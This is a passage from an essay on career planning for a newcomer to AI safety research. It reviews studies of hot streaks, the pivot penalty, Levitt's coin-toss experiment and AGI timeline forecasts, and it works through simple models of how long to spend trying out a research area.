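The definition of a hot streak comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017). It models a career as having a usual level of impact, which jumps, stays high for a while and then falls back. When the researchers fitted this model to 20,040 scientists, 90% had at least one streak, and about two-thirds of those had only one. Streaks typically lasted 3.7 years and seemed to start at random points in a career. Scientists didn't publish more papers during a streak, but the papers they did publish had more impact.

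The 2021 study used the same 20,040 scientists, all with at least 15 papers and careers of at least 20 years. It added 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors, and looked for something that changed when a streak began.

### How widely a person works

The researchers sorted paintings with a neural network trained to recognise art styles, and grouped films by plot and cast. They linked two of a scientist's papers if both cited the same earlier work, and the link was stronger the more references the papers shared. An algorithm then grouped closely linked papers into clusters, and each cluster counted as a topic.

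They measured the spread of a person's work by its entropy. If someone produces *n* works in a period, and a fraction *p*ᵢ of them belongs to topic *i*, the score is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *n*.

The score is 0 if all the works are on one topic and 1 if each is on a different topic. Suppose the graduate publishes eight papers over a few years. The table uses logarithms to base 2, but any base gives the same score.

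| | Papers on each topic | −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ | Divided by log₂ 8 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Concentrated | 6, 2 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

In the first row, two topics have two papers each, so each has *p* = 1/4 and adds 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. The other four topics have one paper each, so each has *p* = 1/8 and adds 1/8 × 3 = 0.375. The total is 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.375 = 2.5.

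The chemist John Fenn's score fell from 0.55 before his hot streak to 0.25 during it. He had worked on many topics before he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, a way of giving large molecules an electric charge so that chemists can weigh them. This work won him a share of the 2002 Nobel Prize. The painter Jackson Pollock's score fell from 0.59 to 0.25 when he began dripping paint onto his canvases.

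The study's topics are narrower than research areas. The algorithm finds clusters within one person's papers, so someone who has only worked on interpretability could still have several topics. Much of the exploring in the study may therefore be more like moving between interpretability problems than leaving interpretability for alignment theory.

### Before and during a streak

The entropy of a person's work might change for many reasons, so Liu and colleagues compared real streaks with random ones. They kept each career as it was but moved the start of the streak to a random point, and repeated this 1,000 times. For artists, directors and scientists, entropy was higher before real streaks than before the random ones, and lower during real streaks than during the random ones. For scientists, the average before a streak was 13.9 standard deviations above the random result, and the average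 during it was 22.7 below. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the differences may still be small, because averages over thousands of careers vary so little that even a small difference can equal many standard deviations.

A second analysis shows the size of the effect more clearly. The researchers divided careers into episodes of exploring, when a person's entropy was above their own average, and focusing, when it was below. They calculated how often a streak started when a person switched from exploring to focusing. The supplement by Liu and colleagues gives the baseline, which is the average chance that a streak starts with an episode of any kind, and the last column is derived from it.

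| | Baseline chance of a streak starting | Increase when focusing follows exploring | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | 4.0% | 20.5% | 4.8% |
| Film directors | 4.2% | 13.8% | 4.8% |
| Scientists | 7.3% | 19.2% | 8.7% |

If 1,000 scientists switch from exploring to focusing, about 87 start a hot streak at that point, compared with 73 at an average episode. The researchers call the effect modest.

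Hot streaks were less likely than the baseline to start after exploring that didn't lead to focusing, or with focusing that didn't follow exploring. This doesn't mean that either pattern does harm, because the baseline is an average over all episodes, so if one pattern is above it, others must be below.

### Which topic they pursued

About 80% of the scientists spent their streak on a topic they had already studied. They chose the topic they had tried last slightly less often than chance would predict, 32.7% of the time against 33.6%. They were also less likely than chance to choose the topic they had published on most or the one with the most citations.

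Liu and colleagues conclude that scientists weigh several possibilities before settling on one. But a difference of less than one percentage point is weak support for this, and about a third of the scientists did pursue their latest topic. The researchers also trained a model to predict which topics a scientist would pursue, based on how recent, popular and highly cited each topic was and how many collaborators the scientist had on it. The model was right 89% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing the latest topic. But it only predicts what scientists chose, and nobody knows how well they would have done with another topic.

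### Success may cause the focusing

All this evidence is correlational. Fenn may have succeeded because he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, or he may have concentrated on it because it was already working. If the second explanation is right, a researcher who focuses without having found something promising can't expect the same result.

Liu and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea, that a streak is just a series of papers about one big discovery. They reasoned that if this were true, the most-cited paper should usually come before the second most-cited. They found that it was equally likely to come before or after. This counts against the simplest version, but the first paper on a discovery isn't always the most cited. Other researchers may prefer to cite a later one that makes the method easier to use.

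There is also direct evidence that success makes scientists stay in their current area. Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, found that physicists whose earlier papers had more citations were less likely to enter a new area with their next one. Physicists who frequently changed area had fewer citations over their whole careers, but among those with similar success in their first ten years, the link between changing area and later citations almost disappeared.

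A gambler at a row of slot machines also tries several before settling on one, and he settles because it has started to pay. On this reading, exploring still helps, since it is how he found the machine, but the graduate should narrow down when something is going well. The study gives her no reason to narrow down just because a planned year of exploring has ended.

Another factor, such as a change in collaborators, could also explain both the focusing and the citations. Scientists worked in smaller teams before a streak, and in larger ones with many new collaborators once it began. The researchers checked for new grants, more eminent co-authors, a move to another institution and topics that later became fashionable, and none of these explained the streaks. They acknowledge that they could have missed other causes.

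### Doubts about the streaks themselves

The strongest criticism concerns how the model finds streaks. Higashide, Miura and colleagues (2024), in *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science*, studied 100,000 scientists with more than 30 papers and 20 years of publishing. They point out that the hot-streak model first takes a moving average of impact over about a tenth of a person's papers, which can turn a single success into a streak.

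Suppose a scientist publishes 100 papers, of which 99 have an impact of 1 and one has an impact of 6. The average impact of any ten consecutive papers is 1.5 if they include the successful one and 1 otherwise. Ten raised averages in a row could lead the model to report a ten-paper streak, although nine of those papers were ordinary.

Higashide and colleagues instead counted a streak only if at least three of five successive papers were among the scientist's own top 10%. About 35% of their scientists had one. In their supplement, only 19% of the streaks the model found matched one of these. A simpler version of the model, without the moving average, found streaks in about 30% of people instead of 90%, but they could run this check on only 500 scientists.

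The 2021 study used the original model to decide when each streak began, so some of its results may describe what scientists do around one very successful paper rather than at the start of several good years.

Higashide and colleagues confirmed part of the pattern. Over five successive papers, scientists on a hot streak covered fewer topics than scientists who never had one, and their main topic was less often new to them. But the comparison covered only those five papers, so it doesn't test whether scientists with hot streaks had explored more in the years before, which is the part that matters most for the advice to explore early.

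They also found that streaks are more common near the start and end of a career. Early streaks often involved a few close collaborators, such as a mentor, and a narrow range of topics. So a newcomer who already has a good mentor may be able to do very well without exploring much first.

### Applying the study to newcomers

Both studies leave out people who soon gave up research, which can make exploring look better than it is. Suppose 100 scientists explore widely at first and 100 commit. Within 20 years, 50 of the explorers and 25 of the others leave. Of those who stay, 10 explorers and 12 of the others do outstanding work. The success rate among those who stayed is then 20% for exploring and 16% for committing, but among everyone who started it is 10% and 12%. Liu and colleagues mostly compared people with themselves at other times, so this problem can't account for their whole result,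 but it is still a good reason not to treat the result as a beginner's chances of success.

The study also doesn't show how long the graduate should explore. The researchers compared each streak with a period of the same length just before it, and in one check with the previous five years. They chose those lengths themselves, so the results aren't evidence that four or five years of exploring works better than one. Some scientists' streaks came at the start of their careers, so they had no earlier papers to compare.

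A newcomer's trials may not appear in such data. If she spends three months on evaluations and publishes nothing, her record looks the same as if she had never worked on them. The study can detect exploration only among people who already publish regularly, and they have less to learn about whether research suits them.

Established researchers, however, may have reason to explore again. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) studied about 5,000 academics who started a new line of research after getting tenure. Their papers on the new topics had more impact than their papers continuing the old ones, though both had less impact than their earlier work on the old topics. The comparison includes only people who managed to start something new, so it probably makes trying to do so look more rewarding than it is.

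Yang and colleagues offer more useful evidence for someone starting a career, because they used scientists' early years to predict their later success. They measured how often a scientist's papers entered areas missing from the previous five papers, and how far each paper's topics were from those of the previous five. About 14% of physicists moved often but not far. Those who did so in their first four years later got 19% more citations per paper than physicists who moved rarely but far, after adjustments for earlier success and other differences. Their advantage over all other physicists combined was about 10%. The pattern also held in chemistry and biomedicine.

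Those figures still can't prove that moving often helps, but they suggest that the graduate should begin with areas close to interpretability. That also fits the pivot penalty, which is the tendency for papers far from a scientist's earlier work to have less impact.

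## A study of 25.8 million papers: what changing research area costs

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measured the pivot penalty in 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015 and found that it had grown over the decades. The graduate would want to know how large the penalty would be if she left interpretability for evaluations or theory, and how long it would last.

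### How the study measures a pivot

Hill and colleagues compared the journals that a paper cites with the journals its author's papers had cited in the previous three years. Each set of references becomes a list of counts, with one entry for each of about 40,000 journals. If *a* is the list for the earlier papers and *b* is the list for the new one, the size of the pivot is

1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

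The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if the lists contain the same journals in the same proportions and 0 if they have no journal in common, so a pivot can range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a researcher's recent papers cited journal A 6 times, journal B 8 times and journal C never. Her new paper cites A 3 times, B 4 times and C 12 times. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 6 × 3 + 8 × 4 + 0 × 12 = 50. The lengths of the two lists are √(6² + 8²) = 10 and √(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13. The similarity is 50/130, or 0.38, and the pivot is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The pivot would have been 0 if she had cited only A and B in the same proportions as before, and 1 if she had cited only C.

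The measure depends on the author as well as the subject. In an example from Hill and colleagues, three researchers who all published on COVID-19 in 2020 had pivots of 0.95, 0.51 and 0.18.

If a database merged two scientists with the same name, it would show large pivots that never happened. To check for this, the researchers compared 158 papers by ten random authors with pivots above 0.95 against CVs, personal websites and other public profiles. They confirmed the authorship of all ten high-pivot papers and the large majority of the others.

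### The size of the penalty

A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited from its year and field. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest.

Part of this gap comes from differences between the people who pivot and those who don't. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, which removes lasting differences in talent or reputation, the penalty shrank but didn't disappear. Many scientists never write a hit, so the researchers also used smoother citation measures for these comparisons.

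Large pivots also did worse at the very top of the citation range, so there is no sign in the papers that the lower average comes with a better chance of an exceptional result. People following 80,000 Hours' upside strategy might accept many disappointing results for such a chance.

The penalty also applied early in careers, which weakens the common argument that young researchers can move freely because they have little to lose. However, the study compares papers with a researcher's earlier ones and includes only people with at least five, so the graduate, who has done only one course project, wouldn't be in it.

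*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) covers applicants to PhD programmes, whose position is closer to hers. Those who applied to a discipline other than their own were less likely to get in, even though they had no scientific reputation or professional network to lose. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline, although the study describes this evidence as only suggestive.

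Among those who enrolled, pivoters were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional publication records or citation counts. A mathematician who wants to do a PhD in machine learning should therefore probably find a mentor in the field before applying. A mentor would improve her chances of admission and might prepare her better for the work.

### Retractions and COVID-19

Researchers often change research area because their work is going badly. Their later papers might have done poorly in any area, and the pivot would be wrongly blamed for problems that came before it. Comparing papers by the same person doesn't solve this, because someone can run out of ideas halfway through a career.

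Hill and colleagues looked for events that led researchers to make unplanned changes of direction. One was the retraction of a paper they had built on. A journal retracts a paper when its results turn out to be unreliable, and researchers who relied on it may have to work on something else. The study drew on 13,455 retracted papers and compared affected researchers with a similar control group, before and after the retraction. The affected researchers moved further from their earlier work, and the impact of their papers fell.

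Comparing the change in each group removes trends that affect everyone. Suppose the hit rate falls from 6% to 4% among affected researchers and from 6% to 5.5% in the control group. The retraction would then account for a fall of 1.5 percentage points, not 2. But a retraction can also lower researchers' citations even if they stay in the same research area, because readers may trust their earlier work less or the whole subject may lose its appeal.

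COVID-19 doesn't have that problem, because it drew researchers towards a subject instead of driving them out of one. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers from 2020 that mentioned the disease or the virus in their titles or abstracts. Interest was enormous, and hardly anyone could have chosen their earlier work to prepare for it. The penalty still appeared, with papers having less impact the further their authors had moved from their earlier work.

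The scientists who moved furthest may still have differed from the rest. Some may have had little else to work on, and many were in a hurry. But the retraction test has a quite different weakness, and it would be a coincidence if two unrelated errors produced the same pattern. Moving a long way therefore probably lowers a paper's impact, at least at first. The two tests are much less informative about someone who spends several months learning a new area before publishing in it, because people who moved after a retraction or during a pandemic may have had no time to prepare.

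### What citations and journals miss

A paper's citation count often doesn't match its usefulness. An evaluation that persuades one company to delay a dangerous model, for example, may get few citations. Hill and colleagues partly address this by also studying patents, whose value they estimated from how the company's share price moved on the day the patent was issued. Larger pivots were associated with less valuable patents. This measure is closer to practical use than a citation count, but it reflects the profits investors expected, which can be a poor guide to the value of safety research.

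Citations also depend on who reads a paper, so a newcomer's good work may go unnoticed because nobody in the area knows her. The effect of recommendation letters on PhD admissions suggests that connections explain some of the penalty, while the lower graduation rate suggests that pivoters also find the work harder. A *Nature* editorial, as reported in Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*, argued that science should encourage and reward people who explore new fields. Even if institutions ought to remove the penalty, someone choosing an area now still has to expect it.

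The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, commissioned only one evaluation of an earlier version of the study, so what follows is one expert's view (Kao and Reinstein, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, 2025). *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data and the broad applicability of the method. But the evaluator thought that the benefits of pivoting needed more attention, that the rewards might come later, and that journals' preferences might have changed over time. The evaluator also questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

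The published study deals best with the last of these concerns. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis using 154 fields instead of journals and still found a penalty. Pivots were smaller on this measure, and only 5% of papers scored above 0.5, because different journals often belong to the same field.

For AI safety, though, even journals may be too coarse. The database treats a preprint server, where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal, as a single venue. Suppose three-quarters of the references in both interpretability and evaluations papers are to the same server. Even if the two areas have no other venue in common, the similarity between them is at least

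0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.9,

so the graduate's pivot would be 0.1 at most. By this measure, she would hardly have moved. A move to alignment theory could score higher if theorists cite mathematics and philosophy journals. The hit rate of 2.2% therefore describes much longer moves than most of those within AI safety, such as leaving biology for machine learning.

### The first paper and the years after it

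The concern about later rewards is the most serious for anyone using the study to plan a career. The study compares each paper with its author's previous three years of work. If the graduate publishes on interpretability for several years and then moves to evaluations, her first evaluations paper will count as a pivot. If she stays in evaluations, four years later her papers will be close to everything in the comparison period, and any hits will count in favour of small pivots. The study therefore measures the penalty for arriving in a new area, but doesn't credit the move with what the person achieves after settling in.

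Studies of whole careers are more favourable to moving, but they are less able to separate cause from effect. In Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields*, an analysis of 14,000 physicists found that those who entered a new field and stayed there tended to write papers that were cited more than their earlier ones. People whose moves went badly are less likely to have stayed, so the result overstates an average newcomer's prospects. The physicist An Zeng also asked whether the move or the idea came first. Some scientists may change field because they already have an exciting idea to pursue there, and someone who moves without one can't expect to do as well.

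Alex J. Yang (2025), in *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science*, studied a different kind of success in 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers from 1950 to 2020. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on the subject, Yang found that papers were 39% more likely to be disruptive for each standard deviation of extra topic switching. A disruptive paper is one that later researchers use in place of the work it was based on. The usual index for this is

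(*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*),

where *i* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only its references. If the counts are 6, 2 and 2, the paper scores 0.4.

A paper can score highly on this index and still get few citations, so Yang's result doesn't contradict the pivot penalty. The index may also give misleadingly high scores to people who have just moved. If a statistician writes a paper on evaluations and cites statistics papers that nobody else in the area reads, her readers will cite her without citing her references. That raises her score even if she has only applied a standard method from her old field.

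Scientists who switched topics often in their first 12 years tended to publish less overall, while those who switched often later tended to publish more, according to *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2019). At every stage, frequent switchers had fewer citations per paper. The study sorted each scientist's papers into topics much as the hot-streak study did. These results count against exploring early, but early switchers may have struggled to find a topic that worked, and the established scientists who switched later may have had large groups to help them. It is unclear whether switching is becoming more common, since Zeng and colleagues found an increase and Yang found a decline, probably because they measure switching differently.

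*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. Those who worked most widely across fields published far fewer papers a year than specialists, but throughout their careers they were more likely to write papers among the 5% most disruptive. Near the end of their careers, they were about as likely to write such papers as specialists were at the start. Like most studies of long careers, this one leaves out scientists who quit early.

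Some evidence suggests that exploring early builds lasting skills. In a 2025 study described by the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, Pauline Mattsson and Sotaro Shibayama examined how scientists choose topics early in their careers. They concluded that trial and error while preparing for a topic develops creative skills that are useful in other topics, and that the effects last more than ten years after a scientist switches. If that is right, the graduate could benefit from her time on evaluations even if she goes back to interpretability, and comparing the citations of individual papers would not show that benefit.

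These results make it easier to reconcile the pivot penalty with the finding that scientists often explore before a hot streak. Hill and colleagues measured how individual papers do when a scientist changes area, whereas the hot-streak study looked at sequences of papers written over years. A scientist could write several little-noticed papers on different topics, find one that suits her and then do her best work on it. Her early papers would show a pivot penalty, and the whole sequence would show a hot streak after exploration. Most scientists in the hot-streak study had already worked on the topic of their streak, so many of their most successful papers would probably count as small pivots.

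Suppose a researcher has a 5% chance of a hit with each paper if she stays in her current area. If she moves, her chance is 2% for each of her first two papers and 8% for each one after that. Staying looks clearly better over the first two papers, but by the fourth the expected number of hits is the same either way. After ten papers, she can expect 0.68 hits if she moved (2 × 0.02 + 8 × 0.08) and 0.5 if she stayed. If her chance rises only to 5% after the first two papers, she never makes up the loss.

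Both studies therefore support focusing once someone has found the right topic. They differ on whether the weaker papers beforehand were worthwhile. The evidence that they were is less strong, because the hot-streak effect was modest and may partly reflect success leading researchers to focus.

### Adding a switching cost to the trial model

The model of one trial can include the cost of moving. Suppose the graduate loses *s* years of output in the new area, where she would otherwise produce *m* units a year. She then produces *m*(*T* − *c* − *s*) units if the trial finds a better area and *T* − *c* if it doesn't, so her expected total is

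*pm*(*T* − *c* − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(*T* − *c*).

Trying wins if this is more than *T*, which rearranges to

*T* > *c*(1 + 1/(*p*(*m* − 1))) + *sm*/(*m* − 1).

The first term is the old threshold and the second is the extra horizon she needs because of the time lost to switching. For a one-year trial with a one in five chance of tripling her output, losing six months to the switch raises the threshold from 3.5 years to 4.25.

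The second term, for switching, doesn't include the chance of success, *p*, because she switches only if she finds something better. The size of the improvement matters a lot. The table keeps the one in five chance of success and the one-year trial.

| Yearly output in the better area (*m*) | Threshold with no switching cost | With 6 months lost | With 1 year lost | With 3 years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
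| 3 | 3.5 years | 4.25 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 6 years | 7 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| 1.5 | 11 years | 12.5 years | 14 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 26 years | 29 years | 32 years | 44 years |

If switching areas brings an improvement of a fifth, a researcher needs a horizon six years longer for each year she loses in the switch. Someone with ten years of specialist capital might lose much more than six months, so she should require a larger improvement than a beginner would.

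The pivot penalty is difficult to convert into years, but a deliberately pessimistic estimate is possible. The largest pivots produced hits about 70% less often than the smallest. If the graduate's output were 70% lower when she arrived, and the shortfall shrank steadily to nothing over three years, she would lose about one year's output in total, and her threshold would be about five years. She should normally lose much less output by moving from interpretability to evaluations, because the 70% figure compares the two extremes of the study, includes differences between people, and counts hits instead of useful work.

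She may also lose time returning to interpretability after a failed trial, if someone else has taken her place or her knowledge has gone out of date. Suppose she loses *r* years this way. This adds *r*(1 − *p*)/(*p*(*m* − 1)) to the threshold, or 2*r* with the original numbers. Losing six months on returning therefore adds a year, more than the nine months added by the same loss on moving, because the trial fails four times out of five. Before she starts, it would be worth asking whether she can keep her place or stay in touch with the interpretability team.

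### Levitt's coin tosses

People who overestimate how much changing research area will set them back may stay in the wrong area for years. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) reports the coin-flipping experiment behind 80,000 Hours' advice on quitting. Levitt recruited people who couldn't make up their minds about something and agreed to toss a virtual coin on a website. They chose the decision, such as whether to quit a job or go on a diet, and heads usually meant making the change. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later, and invited them to name a friend or relative who could check their answers.

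The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, of which 2,186 were about quitting a job. Because the coin fell at random, people who got heads were on average like those who got tails. Comparing people who changed with people who didn't would be misleading, because those who quit may have had better offers waiting.

After two months, people whose coin favoured a change were 25 percentage points more likely to report having made it than people whose coin favoured no change. The difference was 11 points for decisions that Levitt classed as important, and only 6 for quitting a job.

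To estimate how making a change affected happiness, Levitt divided the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share who had made the change. For important decisions, after six months, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier on a scale of 1 to 10, and the share who had changed was 11.2 percentage points higher. If the coin affected happiness only by persuading people to change, those it persuaded gained about 0.24/0.112, or 2.15 points, on average.

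| Decision, after six months | Extra share who changed if the coin favoured it | Estimated effect of changing on happiness | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 21.1 points | +0.48 | 0.21 |
| Important decisions | 11.2 points | +2.15 | 0.65 |
| Less important decisions | 29.5 points | −0.08 | 0.19 |
| Quitting a job | 7.0 points | +5.20 | 2.31 |
| Going back to school | 13.3 points | +0.01 | 1.28 |
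| Starting a business | 7.7 points | +5.26 | 5.71 |

The estimated effect of quitting a job is enormous but very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 9.7 points. Only 908 people with the job question answered the six-month survey, so if half of them got heads, the coin toss led only about 32 of those to quit. The two-month estimate was 0.9 points with a standard error of 1.8, which is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or considerable harm.

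The calculation is also sensitive to small errors. If getting heads made people 0.1 points happier for some other reason, perhaps relief at having an answer, dividing by 0.07 would add 1.4 points to the estimated benefit of quitting. Levitt also found that people who had followed the coin were more likely to answer the survey. Going by reports from friends and relatives, 86% of those who followed it answered, compared with 80% of those who didn't. He thought this might account for a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions, but he found no strong sign that it distorted the happiness estimates.

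The participants were mostly young, educated followers of Levitt's popular work who were willing to let a coin influence their lives. All of them were undecided, so the result is more relevant to researchers who have been wondering for months whether to leave than to those who are content. If undecided people judged their options well, changing and staying should have worked out about equally well. The gains from changing suggest that they were too cautious.

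However, Levitt measured happiness while Hill and colleagues measured citations, and a researcher could be much happier after moving and still publish less successful papers for several years. Happiness does affect research output if, as Ngo thought, people rarely do well at work they don't enjoy. But many people who quit a job were probably escaping a bad manager or a long commute, and a safety researcher could often do that by changing employer within the same area, as Nanda did, without incurring a pivot penalty. The decision in the experiment most like learning a new research area was going back to school, where the estimated gain in happiness after six months was almost exactly zero. That estimate is imprecise too, and six months into a course is early to judge it.

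People's finances may matter too. For important decisions, participants with incomes above $50,000 gained an estimated 3.1 points from changing, compared with 0.6 for those with lower incomes. The difference could be due to chance, but a researcher with savings can more easily get through the months of weaker work that follow a move.

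## Career advice when the horizon may be short

A newcomer to AI safety can't know whether she has three or thirty years to do useful work. Advisers who told people to explore early mostly had 40-year careers in mind, and since 2025 they have been revising that advice for people who may have far less time.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours has put AI risks first since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in many other areas. In April 2025 it decided to focus on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. According to *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the organisation's staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought people had limited time to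 influence it before laws and norms settled. The organisation kept its older articles online but planned little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, so it now offers less help to someone still choosing between AI safety and, say, preventing nuclear war.

The announcement originally referred to AGI "by 2030". After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. It gave neither period a probability above 50%.

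In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, Todd reasoned that AGI might arrive in three to five years, but that unusually good opportunities to help would probably continue for another one to ten years while people first put it to use. He therefore advised people to plan for a period of 4–15 years, so a person's career horizon can be much longer than their AI timeline. Todd thought people under 24 should mostly build career capital, people over 30 should mostly use the skills they already have, and those in between could do either. He advised anyone still unsure to run some small tests, make a guess, try it for 3–12 months and then reconsider. 80,000 Hours had earlier put the time for exploring at 2–8 years.

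By May 2026, Todd was planning around three scenarios, which he described in an interview for 80,000 Hours:

- The leading AI companies are right, and AI can do AI research by itself within a couple of years. AGI follows in perhaps 2028–2030.
- The companies are too optimistic about bottlenecks such as the supply of computing power, and AI reaches that point in the early 2030s.
- Current methods run out of steam or become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

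Later forecasts mostly give short timelines, but they vary widely. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's summary of an August 2026 interview. Rodriguez and Cox report a similar view from Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that AI systems were improving very quickly at designing experiments. Putting its estimate into an existing forecasting model moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, assuming that the trend continues and that the tests resemble real AI research.

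The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that a single date hides most of what forecasters believe. His median is 2038 for AI that has doubled the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. Ord gives Kokotajlo's median as 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all intellectual work, with an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050.

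The horizon also depends on politics. Kokotajlo has proposed about a decade of slower and more open AI development, and Irving wants companies to slow down now. Either slowdown would give newcomers more time.

### Moving into the field in three months

Todd said in the May interview that people often make dramatic career changes within months. They take a crash course on the field's main problems and organisations, choose a broad type of work, talk to as many people in it as they can, and apply for every suitable job and fellowship. They also do a project in their spare time to show employers what they can do. Todd suggests asking people at an organisation what they would do next to have the best chance of getting a job there in three months.

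An adviser at 80,000 Hours, who has spoken with hundreds of people about working on AI risks, thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months. The adviser recommends a "ladder of cheap tests". A newcomer starts with experiments that take a weekend or a few evenings, such as a short technical course or a blog post about a think tank's report, and notices what she enjoys and gets better at. Next, she moves on to fellowships and job applications, where people who know the work give her feedback.

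A ladder of increasingly long tests can save a great deal of time. If the graduate spent three months on each of the six research areas other than interpretability, testing them all would take a year and a half. She could instead spend a weekend on each, two weeks on each of the best two, and three months on the better of those, which would take only about four months of working time. With a one in five chance of tripling her output, the year and a half is worthwhile if her horizon is longer than 5¼ years, and the ladder is worthwhile if it is longer than about 14 months. A weekend is a poor test, and she might reject the area that would have suited her best. But even if this halves her chance of success, the ladder is still worthwhile if her horizon is longer than about two years.

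The evidence for the three-month figure is thin. The adviser reports that almost everyone who found work had followed these steps, but we can't tell from this how many people followed them and failed. Todd warns that many of the jobs are very competitive, and advises people who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, for example at a startup or in government. Three months is probably a fair estimate of how long a capable person needs to become a credible applicant, but finding a job may take much longer.

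Someone can also get into the field quickly without finding the right area within it. If she applies everywhere and her only offer is in AI control, she will probably work on control. That may be a good decision if she thinks her horizon is short, but she hasn't learned whether she would have done better at evaluations.

### A horizon of 3, 8 or 30 years

In the model of one trial, a short horizon weakens the case for long trials far more than for short ones. Suppose the graduate has three years left and a one in five chance of finding an area where she would produce three times as much. If she spends a year on the trial, she can expect to produce 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 units of research, slightly less than the 3 she would produce by committing. If she spends three months, she can expect 2.75 × 1.4 = 3.85 units. Any trial shorter than about ten months is worthwhile. The three-month trial would be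 worthwhile even if she lost another six months of output by moving to the new area.

In reality, she doesn't know she has three years. Suppose horizons of 3, 8 and 30 years, which roughly match Todd's scenarios, are equally likely. The table compares two options, committing and doing a one-year trial, first with the original odds and then with a one in ten chance of only doubling her output.

| Horizon | Output if she commits | One-year trial, *p* = 0.2 and *m* = 3 | One-year trial, *p* = 0.1 and *m* = 2 |
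|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 8 years | 8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30 years | 30 | 40.6 | 31.9 |
| Average | 13.7 | 17.7 | 13.9 |

With the original odds, she loses 0.2 units if the horizon is short and gains 1.8 or 10.6 if it is longer. With the weaker odds, she loses in two cases out of three but still gains slightly on average.

The gain from a trial grows in proportion to the horizon, so a researcher should compare her average horizon, not her median, with the horizon the trial needs to pay off. In this example, the trial with weaker odds needs 11 years. She would reject it if she planned around her median of 8 years, but her average is 13.7 years, which is long enough to justify the trial. A small chance of a very long career can raise the average well above the median.

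This assumes that a year of work is worth the same whichever horizon turns out to be right. Many people disagree, because if AGI arrives in three years, the world will be less prepared and fewer people will be working on safety, so each year of work may matter more. To allow for this, we can give more weight to the 3-year row. With the original odds, the one-year trial gains a combined 12.4 units in the two longer horizons and loses 0.2 in the shortest. It is still better unless a year of work in the shortest case is worth more than 62 times a year in the others, which hardly anyone believes. With the weaker odds, the combined gain is only 1.6 units and the loss is 0.8, so the trial stops being worthwhile if a year in the shortest case is worth more than twice as much, as plenty of people believe it is.

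She can avoid most of this problem by shortening the trial. Even with the weaker odds and only three years left, a three-month trial gives 2.75 × 1.1, or about 3.03 units, slightly more than committing. So she needs to settle her view of AI timelines only if she is considering a trial of a year or more with modest prospects.

### Act as if time is short, or plan for longer

Some people take the argument about preparedness further and say that newcomers should act as if AGI is coming soon. As Todd described their reasoning in the interview, the short scenarios are the most dangerous and the most neglected, so a person can make the most difference by working on them. If AGI turns out to be further away, she can find something else to do, as long as she hasn't given up too many other options. Nanda, who refuses to give his own timelines in public, told 80,000 Hours that much of the work people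 do for short timelines looks good under longer ones too.

The opposing argument is that a newcomer might do more good by betting on the medium scenario, even though she could be too late. A student who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029, and she can do little before then. But according to Todd, someone who spends ten years working her way up in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much.

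Todd's position lies between these views. A person's ability to help grows with experience, but her leverage, the difference a given amount of good work makes, falls as the problem becomes less neglected. He concludes that people should plan for a horizon somewhat longer than the shortest scenario. Some invented figures illustrate how the answer depends on the person.

| Years from now | Leverage | Newcomer's ability | Newcomer's impact | Established researcher's ability | Established researcher's impact |
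|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 | 11 | 7.7 |
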